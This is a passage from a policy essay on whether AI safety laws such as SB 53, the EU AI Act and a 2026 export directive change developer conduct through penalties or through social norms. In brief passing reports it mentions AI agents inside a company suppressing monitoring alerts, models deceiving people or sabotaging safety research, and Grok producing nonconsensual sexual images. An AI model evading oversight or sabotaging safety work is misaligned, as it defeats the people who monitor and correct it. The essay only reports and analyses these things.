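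In its defence, OpenAI points to what is normal in the industry. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports Pusateri's statement that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. Bonta answers that new technology does not put its makers above the law. If a court accepted OpenAI's argument, a poor industry standard could shield a company from liability, whereas rejecting it would give developers a reason to raise the standard together.

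Bonta may have sued OpenAI first for a simpler reason. OpenAI's agents had attacked an identifiable company, and his office already knew OpenAI unusually well. His office had spent a year and a half investigating OpenAI's restructuring plans, and in October 2025 it secured concessions that included a promise to prioritise safety (California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025)). OpenAI knew in July 2026 that Bonta had recently bargained with it over safety, which may have encouraged it to come forward.

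It is too early to see whether the suit has changed how OpenAI tests its models. The company had announced its most burdensome known precautions before the investigation began. The suit could lead other developers to disclose either less or more. Bonta used OpenAI's admissions against it, including its report in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. Another developer might conclude that publishing such findings gives prosecutors evidence. But Bonta also accuses OpenAI of hiding too much, so a developer could equally conclude that partial disclosure is riskier than full disclosure.

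### The record of SB 53

There is no public sign that California has sought a penalty under SB 53 in the law's first eleven months. The state might be conducting confidential inquiries, but it can obtain a penalty only by suing, and a lawsuit would normally be public. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

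The clearest public accusation came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53's requirement that large developers follow their own frameworks. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said was the first to reach the "high" cybersecurity risk level in the company's Preparedness Framework. The framework called for special safeguards at this level against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI released the model without these safeguards.

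According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, OpenAI denied the allegation and argued that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified this in the safety report published with GPT-5.3-Codex. It said the model lacked such autonomy, but also that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on substitute tests and expert judgement. The Midas Project replied that an older and weaker OpenAI model already led international benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, had read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

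Bonta's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public penalty followed. The dispute shows how hard it is to punish a company for breaking a rule it wrote itself. OpenAI chose the wording, explained it when releasing the model, and had its own staff judge whether the model met the condition. A prosecutor would have to prove that OpenAI's reading was wrong or, if it was right, that the company had misjudged the model's autonomy. The fine is so small that this may not be worth the effort.

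The accusation may still have influenced OpenAI's decision in May to keep its legal framework separate from its voluntary one. Keeping them separate would make another such accusation harder to sustain. But Anthropic had done the same before anyone alleged a violation, so OpenAI might have done it anyway. If the accusation contributed, the threat of enforcement led OpenAI to promise less in the document the state can enforce, which is probably not what the legislature wanted.

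Developers have also responded differently to the same unenforced law. AB 2013, California's law on disclosing training data, took effect on the same day as SB 53. According to a commentary by Sokhansanj for the Institute for Law & AI, OpenAI and Anthropic posted disclosures before the state had enforced the law, while xAI sued to block it, arguing that it forced the company to reveal trade secrets and violated its freedom of speech. The threat of punishment alone cannot explain the difference, because all three companies faced the same law. They may differ in what they would lose by disclosing, or in how much they care about appearing cooperative. xAI's lawsuit is still some evidence for deterrence, because a company that expected no enforcement would have had less reason to pay lawyers to fight the law.

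### The EU's new powers

The European Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August. By early December, there was no public record of it fining a model provider or opening a formal case against one. The office can also evaluate models itself and require corrections, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*.

Four months is a short time for a regulator that must gather evidence and hear the company's side before it fines anyone. The absence of fines is therefore weak evidence about whether companies are complying or whether the office is willing to punish them. The office's August requests for information may have changed conduct, because companies that receive one have to find out what their staff have been doing and answer in writing. Any such change would have happened in correspondence that outsiders cannot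 read.

Separate rules on labelling AI-generated content also took effect on 2 August, and the Commission published a list of more than 180 organisations that had signed a voluntary code on how to meet them. The timing fits deterrence, since signing gives a company a documented way to show compliance with a duty it will have anyway, but it also fits companies wanting to join their peers. Either way, signing requires little of a company, and the number of signatures does not measure how many companies label their content properly.

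### The export-control directive

The federal government prompted the fastest change in a developer's conduct. On 12 June 2026, it issued an export-control directive barring non-citizens from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, CSIS reports. Anthropic withdrew both models and restored them on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

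Deterrence explains the withdrawal well. A violation would have been easy to detect, since officials could check whether the models were still available. Export-control law also provides for prison sentences for individuals who wilfully break it, so managers risked more than a fine paid by shareholders. A skipped safety test under SB 53 would not be easy to detect and carries no prison sentence. Anthropic might have obeyed without weighing these risks, because most established companies assume they must follow a direct order from the national government. That assumption is a kind of norm, but it is about obeying the state and has little to do with AI safety.

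The directive controlled who could use the models, and there is no public evidence that it changed how Anthropic tests them. Two months earlier, Anthropic had restricted the release of Mythos for its own reasons. The model's reported ability to find thousands of software vulnerabilities had alarmed the White House. The directive went further than Anthropic's own limits, and its restrictions ended when the government allowed them to.

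Lawfare reports that OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, although the executive order issued that June had created only a voluntary programme for giving officials early access to models. OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a rival, and its caution resembles the response of workplaces in Johnson's study that improved their compliance after OSHA publicised a neighbour's violations. But OpenAI may also have had its own doubts about releasing a model so good at hacking, and it already had an agreement to let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate models before release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI made similar agreements in 2026. CSIS links those agreements to a wider rise in official concern after Mythos, so the directive does not explain all of this cooperation.

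Lawfare calls the result a de facto licensing system. If that is right, the threat works without fines because companies believe the government could block their next release. Companies can comply quickly with such a threat without learning what a safe model looks like, especially if officials do not explain their decisions. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information (November 2026).

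### Grok's sexualised images

At the end of 2025, people began using xAI's chatbot, Grok, to produce large numbers of sexualised images of real women and children without their consent. Many of the images spread on X, a social network in the same corporate group. xAI had built and marketed a "spicy mode" for explicit content. One analysis found that more than half of 20,000 images Grok generated between Christmas and New Year showed people in minimal clothing, some of whom appeared to be children.

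California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation into xAI in the week of 12 January 2026. On 16 January he ordered the company to stop creating and distributing nonconsensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material, and gave it five days to confirm what steps it was taking, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026). The letter cited laws on both kinds of material and on unfair competition. None of these laws was written for frontier AI, and some carry criminal penalties.

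xAI had made its main changes before the letter arrived. On 9 January it restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers, and on 14 January X announced that it had blocked Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. The letter did not cause those changes, but the threat of enforcement may have. Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok by then, and Britain's communications regulator had opened an investigation. The European Commission had ordered X to preserve documents about Grok, and it had fined X €120 million in December under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. X knew from experience that this regulator was prepared to punish it.

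The order of events favours the deterrence explanation. xAI first kept the feature for paying customers, and restricted it more broadly only after governments began to act. Any disapproval from other developers had not stopped xAI from selling the "spicy mode". Still, public anger was growing during the same two weeks, and xAI may have feared losing advertisers or its place in the app stores more than it feared any regulator. Because these pressures coincided, nobody can say how much each contributed.

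The changes were also incomplete. Reuters reporters who tested Grok afterwards still obtained sexualised images of people, in some cases after telling it that the person had not consented. The Commission was evidently not satisfied with the new restrictions, since it opened a formal investigation into X over Grok later in January. The EU has since banned AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images, with effect from 2 December 2026.

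Grok's images were easier to police than the risks SB 53 addresses. Anyone could see them, the victims could complain, and existing law already prohibited much of the material. A regulator has none of these advantages when checking whether a developer has properly tested a model's ability to help build a weapon.

### New York City's hiring-algorithm law

Local Law 144, a New York City law on automated hiring tools, has a longer record than any frontier AI law. It regulates the employers that use the tools, not the companies that develop them, but it relies on disclosure much as SB 53 does. Since July 2023, employers that use these tools to screen candidates have had to commission an independent audit for racial and sex bias, publish a summary and notify the candidates. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day can count as a separate violation.

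For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 of them and notices to candidates from 13. Most of the others may not have broken the law, which applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement and lets each employer decide whether its tool does. A missing report can mean that an employer ignored the law, that it uses no such tool, or that its lawyers decided the tool fell outside the definition. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds nothing cannot tell which explanation is true.

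New York City did little to check whether employers complied with its law on automated hiring tools. The New York State Comptroller's office (2025) found in *Enforcement of Local Law 144* that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints and received only two in two years. When auditors called the city's helpline to complain about a hiring tool, about three quarters of their calls did not reach the department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. If all 17 were real, the department detected about 6 percent of the violations at companies it reviewed, and the chance of detection was even lower at companies it did not review.

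Becker's model predicts widespread non-compliance under these conditions, and the low rate of publication is consistent with that. The low rate is also some evidence against the view that a law changes conduct mainly through its message, since the city had declared that responsible employers audit their hiring tools and publish the results, and few visibly did so. Large AI developers have published safety frameworks although California has sought no penalties. But several of them were doing so before SB 53 existed, whereas few employers had published bias audits before Local Law 144. SB 53's numerical thresholds also leave a large developer little room to argue that the duty to publish does not apply to it.

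Employers also had a legal reason to stay silent, because an audit that revealed bias could help a rejected candidate sue for discrimination. Nearly all the audits that Wright and colleagues found reported ratios above 0.8, meaning that the tool selected or favourably scored the disadvantaged group at more than four fifths of the rate for the most favoured group. American regulators commonly treat a ratio below 0.8 as a rough warning sign of discrimination. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have withheld them, preferring to risk a $500 fine rather than a lawsuit.

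## How a law can change conduct without punishing anyone

New York City's law on hiring tools combined a small fine with a message about good practice, and few employers visibly acted on either. Yet people in the UK largely stayed at home during the first Covid-19 lockdown, although the police issued few fines. Legal scholars explain cases like the UK's by expressive effects, which come from what a law communicates rather than from its penalties. They have proposed several ways these effects could arise, but most depend on people learning something from the law, and AI developers may already know what they would learn from a safety law.

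### Coordination

Most drivers stop at a stop sign even when no police officer is watching, because they want to avoid a collision and expect other drivers to obey the sign too. Such cases are central to the legal scholar Richard McAdams's *The Expressive Powers of Law* (2015). When people need to coordinate and could do so in several ways, a law can make one of them the obvious choice. Nadler's *Expressive Law, Social Norms, and Social Groups* describes how a "No Smoking" rule can work the same way. The rule makes it easier for non-smokers to confront a smoker together, and a smoker who expects this may not light up.

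Two AI labs could face a similar choice over which format to use for reporting safety incidents. If both use the same format, each can learn from the other's reports, and outside evaluators can compare them. Lab A already uses format 1 internally and lab B uses format 2, so each would prefer its own. The benefits in the table are invented and are given in millions of dollars a year.

| | Lab B uses format 1 | Lab B uses format 2 |
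|---|---|---|
| Lab A uses format 1 | A gains 3, B gains 2 | Neither gains |
| Lab A uses format 2 | Neither gains | A gains 2, B gains 3 |

Each lab should use the format it expects the other to use, so both using format 1 and both using format 2 are stable outcomes. Without some signal, though, the labs may pick different formats and gain nothing. Suppose California recommends format 1 and attaches no penalty. Lab B gains 2 if both labs use format 1 and 3 if both use format 2, so it should choose format 1 if it thinks there is more than a 60 percent chance that lab A will (at exactly 60 percent, the expected gains are equal, because 2 × 0.6 = 3 × 0.4). An official recommendation could easily make lab B that confident, since lab A already preferred format 1.

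McAdams also argued that a law can settle details that custom leaves vague, as Roy (2025) explains in *Can Laws Send the Right Message*. SB 53 may have done this for safety frameworks by setting deadlines for reviewing them and justifying changes, but it does not help developers agree on how much testing is enough.

A recommendation changes nothing if a developer gains by breaking the rule whatever others do. The larger developer in the earlier example would have saved $100 million by skipping a test, regardless of its rivals. A recommendation could make a difference if a lab would gladly test as long as its rival did too. Suppose skipping the test is worth 2 to the lab whatever its rival does, while testing is worth 3 if the rival also tests and −4 if the rival skips the test and releases its model first. The lab should then test only if it is at least 86 percent sure that its rival will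 test. A recommendation alone would rarely make it that sure, because it can read the rival's published documents but cannot easily see whether the rival finished a test. The lab might be sure enough if it believed that the state would punish rivals who cheat.

### Information about risks and other people

People can also learn facts from a law. When a legislature requires drivers to wear seatbelts, a driver can infer that legislators have looked at the evidence and think driving without one is dangerous. The driver can also infer that most people approve of seatbelts, and may start wearing one to avoid their disapproval. McAdams counts both as effects of information.

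Frontier developers will rarely learn about technical risks this way, because they train and test the models themselves. But officials receive incident reports from all of these developers, so they could eventually know more about incidents than any single company does. A later rule based on a pattern in those reports might teach developers something new.

Information about attitudes could matter more. An engineer who wants to delay a release may wrongly believe that people at other labs would think the delay excessive, and a law might correct that belief. But the engineer could also learn this without a law. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 showed staff at rival companies what a major competitor approved of, and it would have done so even if the bill had failed.

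People may also refuse to learn from a law. Nadler writes that American cities and states repeatedly proposed taxes on sugary drinks, partly to persuade people that the drinks were unhealthy. Voters objected that the government had no business influencing what they drank. Philadelphia passed a tax in 2016 after its mayor presented it as a way to pay for preschool places and avoided talking about obesity. The city council even extended the tax to diet drinks. AI researchers who think politicians do not understand their work may be just as unwilling to learn from a law.

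### What an act means

Smoking once looked cool to many people but later came to look dirty and unhealthy. According to *Reconceiving the Internal and Social Enforcement Effects of Expressive Regulation* (Geisinger 2016), smoking laws helped cause this change, after which smokers faced ostracism and some felt guilty. Scholars use the term "social meaning" for what an act conveys about the person doing it. Cass Sunstein argued in the 1990s that laws can shape norms through what they express. Robert Cooter suggested that many people feel obliged to obey the law because it is the law, so an act may become less respectable simply by becoming illegal.

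A law can also give people an excuse not to follow a custom. Roy recounts the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's example of duelling. A man who refused to fight risked looking like a coward, but once duelling was illegal, he could say he was obeying the law. In South Korea, where people gave lavish gifts to teachers and officials as a sign of respect, a 2015 law limited such gifts to less than 50,000 won, or about $45. Spending on gifts soon fell, and people could stop giving them without fear of the consequences.

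SB 53 could provide an excuse of this kind inside a company. A safety manager who asks to postpone a launch may look timid or disloyal to colleagues who are racing a competitor. But if the company's safety framework requires a test that isn't finished, the manager can now point out that the law requires the company to follow the framework, and the request looks like ordinary professional care. This could work even if nobody expects a fine, as long as colleagues think the company should obey the law.

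### A model of social image

Bénabou and Tirole (2025), in *Laws and Norms*, combine penalties and norms in one model, in which people care about what their conduct reveals about them. In simplified form, a person complies if

v × e − c + y + μ × (H − S) ≥ 0

Here v is how much the person cares about others, e is how much compliance benefits others, and c is the burden it places on the person. y is the legal incentive, such as the fine the person avoids. H is the average v among people who comply, and S is the average v among people who don't. Observers judge a person by these averages, so H − S is how much complying improves their opinion of the person, and μ is how much that improvement matters. Bénabou and Tirole call the esteem gained by complying honour and the esteem lost by not complying stigma.

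Suppose six developers score 0, 4, 4, 6, 6 and 10 on how much they care about safety. Those that care most comply first.

| Number that comply | Average score of those that comply (H) | Average score of the others (S) | Gain in image (H − S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 7.3 | 2.7 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Developers feel strong pressure to comply when only one of them does, because complying is then admirable, or when only one refuses, because refusing is then disgraceful. The pressure is weakest in between, when observers can infer little about a developer from either choice. Bénabou and Tirole show that this pattern is typical when most people have middling values and few have extreme ones.

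Even a symbolic fine can have a large effect on an easy, visible practice that most people already follow, because each additional person who complies makes refusal look worse. Publishing a safety framework seems to fit this description among the largest American developers. It fits less well among the wider group that signed the Seoul commitments, several of which still had no published framework at the end of 2025.

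Britain's poll tax shows how long the stigma of tax evasion can take to recover. Bénabou and Tirole cite work by Besley, Jensen and Persson on this very unpopular local tax, which replaced a property-based tax from 1990 to 1993. Evasion rose from about 3 percent to about 15 percent. It remained above its old level until at least 2009, long after the property-based tax had returned, probably because refusing to pay had become less shameful.

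In the model, a law has an expressive effect if it changes people's beliefs about how much their conduct affects others (e) or about how much other people care. Bénabou and Tirole calculate that when people learn of a general rise in how much others care, compliance increases just as it would with a larger penalty. The size of a penalty can itself convey information if the lawmaker knows more than the public and penalties are costly to use. A small penalty can imply that "everyone does it, except disreputable people", so little force is necessary, while a large one can imply that the harm is serious. People cannot learn from the size of the penalty how closely their peers are watching them.

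Developers can infer more about lobbying from SB 53's low maximum fine than about the industry's norms or the danger, because they know the legislature lowered the fine under pressure from opponents. Otherwise, a developer might conclude from the low fine that the state trusts the industry, or that it thinks the harm is modest.

Bénabou and Tirole's model does not fully separate norms from deterrence, because μ, the weight people give to their reputation, can include both the pleasure of being well regarded and practical rewards such as a better job.

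### Schauer's objection

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer doubted that laws often change conduct without coercion. In *The Force of Law* (2015) he argued that people mostly do what they want, or what they think is right, unless an external force stops them. He saw no evidence that people willingly set aside their own judgement when they think a law is mistaken. Many who appear to obey out of respect for the law would have acted the same way without it. Even when a law works by provoking neighbours' disapproval, Schauer counted this as coercion, describing the state as "outsourcing its coercive power to private actors".

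McAdams argued that laws can change conduct through expectations and beliefs, even among people who neither fear a penalty nor regard the law as legitimate. A driver at a stop sign, for example, may stop for fear of a crash. Schauer could call that fear an external force too, but Nadler objects that almost any reason for acting would then count as coercion. Much of this dispute is about what "coercion" means. The factual question is whether people would have acted differently without the law.

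Nadler accepts part of Schauer's case. A doctor who believes in assisted dying, or a parent who thinks vaccines are dangerous, probably obeys a law they disagree with only because of the penalty. But people have no strong opinion about much of what the law requires. Someone starting a business who looks up whether it needs a licence usually just wants to do things properly.

AI companies employ people of both kinds. A compliance officer working out what a transparency report must contain is much like the new business owner. A chief executive who thinks a test is useless and expects a rival to launch next week is closer to the reluctant parent. Schauer's argument is persuasive for that executive, and the law will probably need a credible threat.

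Nadler thinks laws influence people mainly through the groups they belong to. In a Turkish study she cites, people's seatbelt use was predicted by their belief that people important to them approved of it, but not by their belief that seatbelts save lives. She adds that the law may have helped create that approval, so Schauer is wrong to treat conduct that follows a norm as if the law had played no part in it. The law's contribution is hard to measure, because people who obey may be thinking only of their friends' approval.

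### Evidence from legal limits, lockdowns and voting

A UK shop may sell alcohol to someone aged 18 years and one month but not to someone aged 17 years and eleven months. The two sales do almost the same harm, so without the law people should judge them almost identically. In *Law and Norms*, Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger (2021) used this reasoning to measure the effect of laws on norms. They described such a sale to 1,248 people in the UK, varying the customer's age, and used similar stories for four other legal limits. Each participant judged only one version of each story. Most could win £30 by matching or predicting the most common answer, so their answers reflected what they thought others approved of.

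Participants rated conduct from −1 (very inappropriate) to +1 (very appropriate). The table shows how much the average rating fell from conduct just inside the law to conduct just outside it, across the groups.

| Legal limit | Fall in the average rating |
|---|---|
| Selling alcohol to a minor | 0.86 to 1.10 |
| Age of consent | 0.74 to 0.96 |
| Carrying undeclared cash through customs | 0.86 to 0.97 |
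| Drink-driving | 0.38 to 0.61 |
| Speeding | 0.27 to 0.78 |

An invented limit, such as 75 mph proposed in a petition, produced no similar fall. The published version, Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger (2023), covers about 7,000 people in the UK, the United States and China. *Equal before the (expressive power of) law?* (Goerges, Lane and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up with around 4,000 participants, confirmed that laws influence norms.

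These experiments are strong evidence about judgements, but they did not measure conduct. They also don't show that a law works without penalties, because all five limits carried penalties. Penalties are part of the explanation that Lane and colleagues propose. Someone who breaks a law despite the risk of punishment reveals how little they care about others, and a criminal record lets other people know. Their model implies that lenient enforcement weakens a law's effect on norms, though they found only limited support for this.

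They found better support for another prediction, that laws affect norms less when a violation could be accidental or is hard to measure. This may explain the weaker results for driving. By the same logic, we would expect researchers to judge a developer more harshly for failing to publish a framework than for cutting a test short, because the developer could blame the shortened test on ambiguous wording. Becker's model also predicts that companies will publish documents more reliably than they finish tests, so observing this pattern would not help us distinguish deterrence from a change in norms.

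Researchers could run a similar experiment on AI using SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations. A model trained with slightly less computing power than that is about as dangerous as one just above the threshold. Researchers could ask AI engineers to judge a developer that kept quiet about an incident involving a model just above the threshold, or one just below it.

The UK's first lockdown provides evidence from outside the laboratory. On 22 March 2020, Prime Minister Boris Johnson was still encouraging people to enjoy parks while keeping two metres apart. The next evening he ordered the country to stay at home. In *How laws affect the perception of norms*, Galbiati, Henry and colleagues compared survey answers in the UK before and after the announcement with answers from other countries on the same days. The analysis covered about 94,500 people.

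After the announcement, people in the UK gave higher estimates of how many of their compatriots supported the measures. The estimates rose by about 14 percentage points for a general curfew, 13 for closing shops, 7 for avoiding gatherings and 3 for not shaking hands. People's own opinions barely changed. Until then, they had underestimated others' support for most of the measures, and the announcement corrected much of that mistake.

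People's behaviour also changed, with little enforcement. Time spent in parks fell by 29 percentage points relative to a winter baseline. Over three months there were fewer than 16,000 fines of £60 each, compared with more than a million fines in France. But Galbiati and colleagues could not directly link people's movements to their beliefs about others. The announcement may also have made people more afraid of the virus, which would have kept many at home regardless of what they thought their neighbours approved of.

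In 1951, five Swiss cantons fined citizens who did not vote, usually less than a dollar. Four of them later abolished both the duty to vote and the fine. Funk (2004), in *Is there an expressive function of Law?*, compared turnout across all the cantons in national elections from 1951 to 1999 and found that abolition reduced turnout by an average of 6 to 10 percentage points. People might have been very sensitive to even a small fine or a little effort, so Funk also examined the introduction of postal voting, which made voting much easier. It had no significant effect on turnout. The published version, Funk (2007), reports the same contrast.

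Funk's study rests on only four changes in the law. Turnout fell by 5 to almost 20 percent in three cantons but did not change significantly in Zurich. Turnout in Zurich had already been falling unusually fast, so the canton may have repealed the duty because the norm had weakened. The effect was largest where most people had been voting, which fits the idea that stigma is strongest when few people refuse to vote.

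If Congress overrode SB 53 and developers then cut back their frameworks, the loss of the fines might not be the only cause, because repeal would also remove the official message that a responsible developer publishes a framework. Swiss voter turnout, for example, fell after cantons abolished a fine for not voting that hardly anyone could have feared. A better test of deterrence would be for California to keep the duty but announce that it would no longer enforce it.

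A law may also convey more when the people it binds have chosen it. Bénabou and Tirole cite an experiment by Tyran and Feld in which players could contribute to a common fund. A penalty too small to deter free-riding had no effect when the experimenters imposed it, but contributions rose significantly when the players had voted for it. *The Democracy Premium in Expressive Law* (Hermstrüwer and Khesali, 2025) reports that revealing the result of a vote reduced theft in a game about stealing without formal enforcement. Developers did not vote on SB 53, but each chose publicly whether to sign the EU's Code of Practice. Rivals may have learned more about one another's attitudes from those signatures than they could from a statute.

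### Do the findings apply to AI companies?

These studies concern individuals, mostly making choices with little money at stake. A Swiss voter gives up perhaps an hour on election day, while a developer that delays a launch may lose millions of dollars. None of the experiments shows that a law's message can outweigh a cost of that size. Expressive effects are therefore more plausible for duties that cost little, such as publishing a document or adopting a reporting format, than for duties that require a long delay.

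Embarrassment can change a company's conduct only through its staff. Researchers may care a great deal about what people at other labs think, because those people include their friends and future employers. But this affects the company's conduct only if the researchers have some say over launches or managers fear they will leave.

Roy argues that a law's message works only if people know the law, and know it better than they know how others behave. Ordinary citizens often do not know the law. In a 2008 German study, fewer than half of people knew of a two-year-old workplace harassment policy. Frontier developers have lawyers to read statutes, but they also read one another's safety frameworks closely, so they can learn little about published practices from a law that copied them. They know much less about their rivals' internal testing, and SB 53's confidential reports do not give them that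 information.

Roy's other condition is that people care about the attitudes of society as a whole and see the law as a good guide to them. AI researchers may care far more about the attitudes of other researchers. Nadler gives the example of parents who refuse vaccines, including affluent families in Malibu and poorer ones in the rural Midwest. They seem largely unmoved by the law because people around them approve of refusing. A law may even provoke resistance. American gun sales, for example, have risen when buyers expected new restrictions. Developers who see AI regulation as an attack on their work could react similarly. *Inexpressive Law* (Carbonara, Parisi and von Wangenheim, 2010) models how laws that oppose entrenched norms can fail to change them. SB 53 largely avoided that danger by following industry practice, but this also meant it had less conduct to change.

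Norms are more likely to work among frontier developers because there are so few of them. According to Geisinger, most legal scholars believe that social pressure works mainly in small, close-knit groups whose members deal with each other regularly. A few rival labs with overlapping professional circles are closer to that kind of group than the population of Switzerland is. But their norms could be strong with little help from the law, because people in such a group can find out directly what their peers think.

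Leaving a law unenforced may also weaken its message over time. Roy warns that people who see others openly ignore laws learn that compliance is unimportant and that the state does not intend to insist on it. SB 53's duty to publish frameworks is fairly safe from this, since anyone can see that the largest developers publish theirs. The duty to follow those frameworks is at greater risk, because developers who believe that their rivals skip promised tests and that California does nothing about it may conclude that skipping tests is normal.

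## How safety practices spread from one developer to the next

Good practices, like bad ones, can spread between developers. A company that sees its rivals publish safety frameworks may feel it should publish one too. If each company that adopts a practice makes the next more likely to adopt it, the practice can spread quickly through an industry. Scholars call this a norm cascade, and a law may be able to start one by changing the conduct of only a few companies.

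### A threshold model

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter assumed that each person in a group will act once enough others have done so for the benefits of acting to exceed the costs. He called that number or proportion of others the person's threshold. In his main example, a riot, the risk of arrest falls as the crowd grows. A few people will break a window when nobody else has, while more cautious people join only after most others have.

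Suppose ten developers, A to J, are deciding whether to publish a safety framework. Going first is a disadvantage because the developer makes promises that its rivals have not made. A will publish whatever the others do, so its threshold is 0. B has a threshold of 1, meaning it will publish once one other developer has. C's threshold is 2, and so on up to J, which waits for the other nine. Once A publishes, B follows, then C, until all ten have published.

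Now suppose that D is slightly more cautious and waits for five others to publish instead of three. A, B and C publish as before, but E needs four others to publish first, so nobody else publishes.

| Situation | Thresholds of developers A to J | Number that publish |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread thresholds | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |
| D becomes more cautious | 0, 1, 2, 5, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 3 |
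| A law then compels D to publish | 0, 1, 2, 0, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |
| Every developer waits for one other | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 |

A law can restart the cascade by compelling D to publish its framework. E then publishes because four developers already have, and the remaining five follow in turn. Deterrence explains why D published but not why the other six did, since they faced no penalty. They still would not have published without the law. A recommendation without a penalty could have the same result if it convinced E that a fourth developer was about to publish. If the gap were larger, the law might have to compel more developers. For example, it would have to compel two if D and E both waited for six others.

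A cascade does not prove that a social norm exists, because the model does not specify why developers wait for one another. They may want their peers' approval, or they may only fear losing business to rivals that have promised less.

Inferring how much an industry cares from the number of adopters is also risky. In the last row of the table, every developer is nearly willing to publish, but none does, because nobody will go first. In Granovetter's own example, a crowd of 100 people had thresholds from 0 to 99, and all of them rioted. When he replaced the person whose threshold was 1 with someone whose threshold was 2, only one person rioted.

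### Stages of adoption and hidden opinions

The political scientists Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, divided the spread of norms among governments into three stages. During emergence, committed campaigners persuade a critical mass of governments to adopt the norm. During the cascade, other governments follow, partly to appear legitimate and partly to fit in or be well regarded. During internalisation, the last stage, people take the norm for granted and rarely discuss it. Women's suffrage, for example, took more than eighty years of campaigning, from 1848 to 1930, to reach twenty countries. About 48 more adopted it in the next twenty years, some without pressure from campaigners at home.

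In the cases Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink reviewed in "International Norm Dynamics and Political Change" (1998), a norm rarely began to spread quickly before about a third of countries had adopted it. Which countries adopted it also mattered. France and Britain probably helped the campaign against landmines more than most countries did, because both produced landmines. The United States refused to join the treaty, but the norm spread anyway.

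Finnemore and Sikkink thought most norms had to be written into formal rules before they could spread rapidly, because rules clarify what counts as a violation. But women's suffrage began to spread rapidly before any international rule required it, so a law can also come after a norm has been widely adopted.

Finnemore and Sikkink suggested looking for norms in the way people justify themselves. The United States felt it had to explain why it still used landmines in Korea, which implied that it recognised a norm against them. OpenAI's conduct in February 2026 looks similar. When the Midas Project accused it of ignoring its own safety framework, OpenAI argued that it had followed the framework, not that frameworks were unimportant. However, SB 53 had made breaking the framework illegal by then, so any competent lawyer would have advised the same answer whether or not OpenAI accepted the norm.

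Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledged that researchers could not say in advance when a norm would tip. The economist Timur Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, gave one reason such shifts surprise people. People who dislike a government tend to hide their views while the opposition looks weak. A small increase in visible opposition persuades some of them to speak up, which encourages others, and a government that seemed secure can lose its support very quickly. A CIA study described the Shah's position as very secure sixteen months before the Iranian monarchy fell, though the revolution looked inevitable afterwards.

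Engineers who want longer tests may be hiding their views in the same way, so a law that revealed how many of them agree could change practice suddenly. An existing norm could also be weaker than it looks if executives who praise safety frameworks in public privately consider them a waste of time. Their support could disappear just as suddenly.

### How large a minority has to be

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues tested whether a committed minority could overturn an established convention. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, participants met a random partner, saw a picture of a face and proposed a name for it. Both earned money if their names matched and lost money if the names differed. Every group soon settled on one name.

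The researchers then added people instructed to keep using a different name. When they made up less than 25 percent of a group, the attempt failed, and on average only 6 percent of the other participants were using the new name at the end. In all five groups where the minority was between 25 and 31 percent, most of the others switched. In one pair of groups, one extra person made the difference between failure and success.

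The experiment shows that tipping points exist, but its 25 percent figure does not easily apply to AI companies. Participants were choosing a name for a face, and any name worked as well as another, so they lost nothing by switching once others had. A developer that delays a launch to finish a test loses sales even if its rivals do the same. Centola and colleagues said they did not expect 25 percent to be universal, and *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) reports estimates from other studies ranging from 3.5 to 40 percent.

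It is also unclear which companies to count. Three companies had published safety frameworks when the Seoul commitments were made in May 2024. They were 19 percent of the original sixteen signatories, 15 percent of the eventual twenty, and 25 percent of the twelve developers that had published frameworks by the end of 2025. A researcher could therefore find a tipping point at 25 percent by choosing the last group.

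A larger experiment helps to explain why the figure varies. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, had 1,020 people choose between blue and green in 54 groups. Everyone preferred blue at first, but their rewards gradually changed until everyone preferred green. Participants paid a penalty if their choice differed from their partner's, and the penalty was largest for those who switched first. In the model behind the experiment, the share of people who must switch before the rest have reason to follow is

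tipping threshold = 0.5 − 0.5 × b/p

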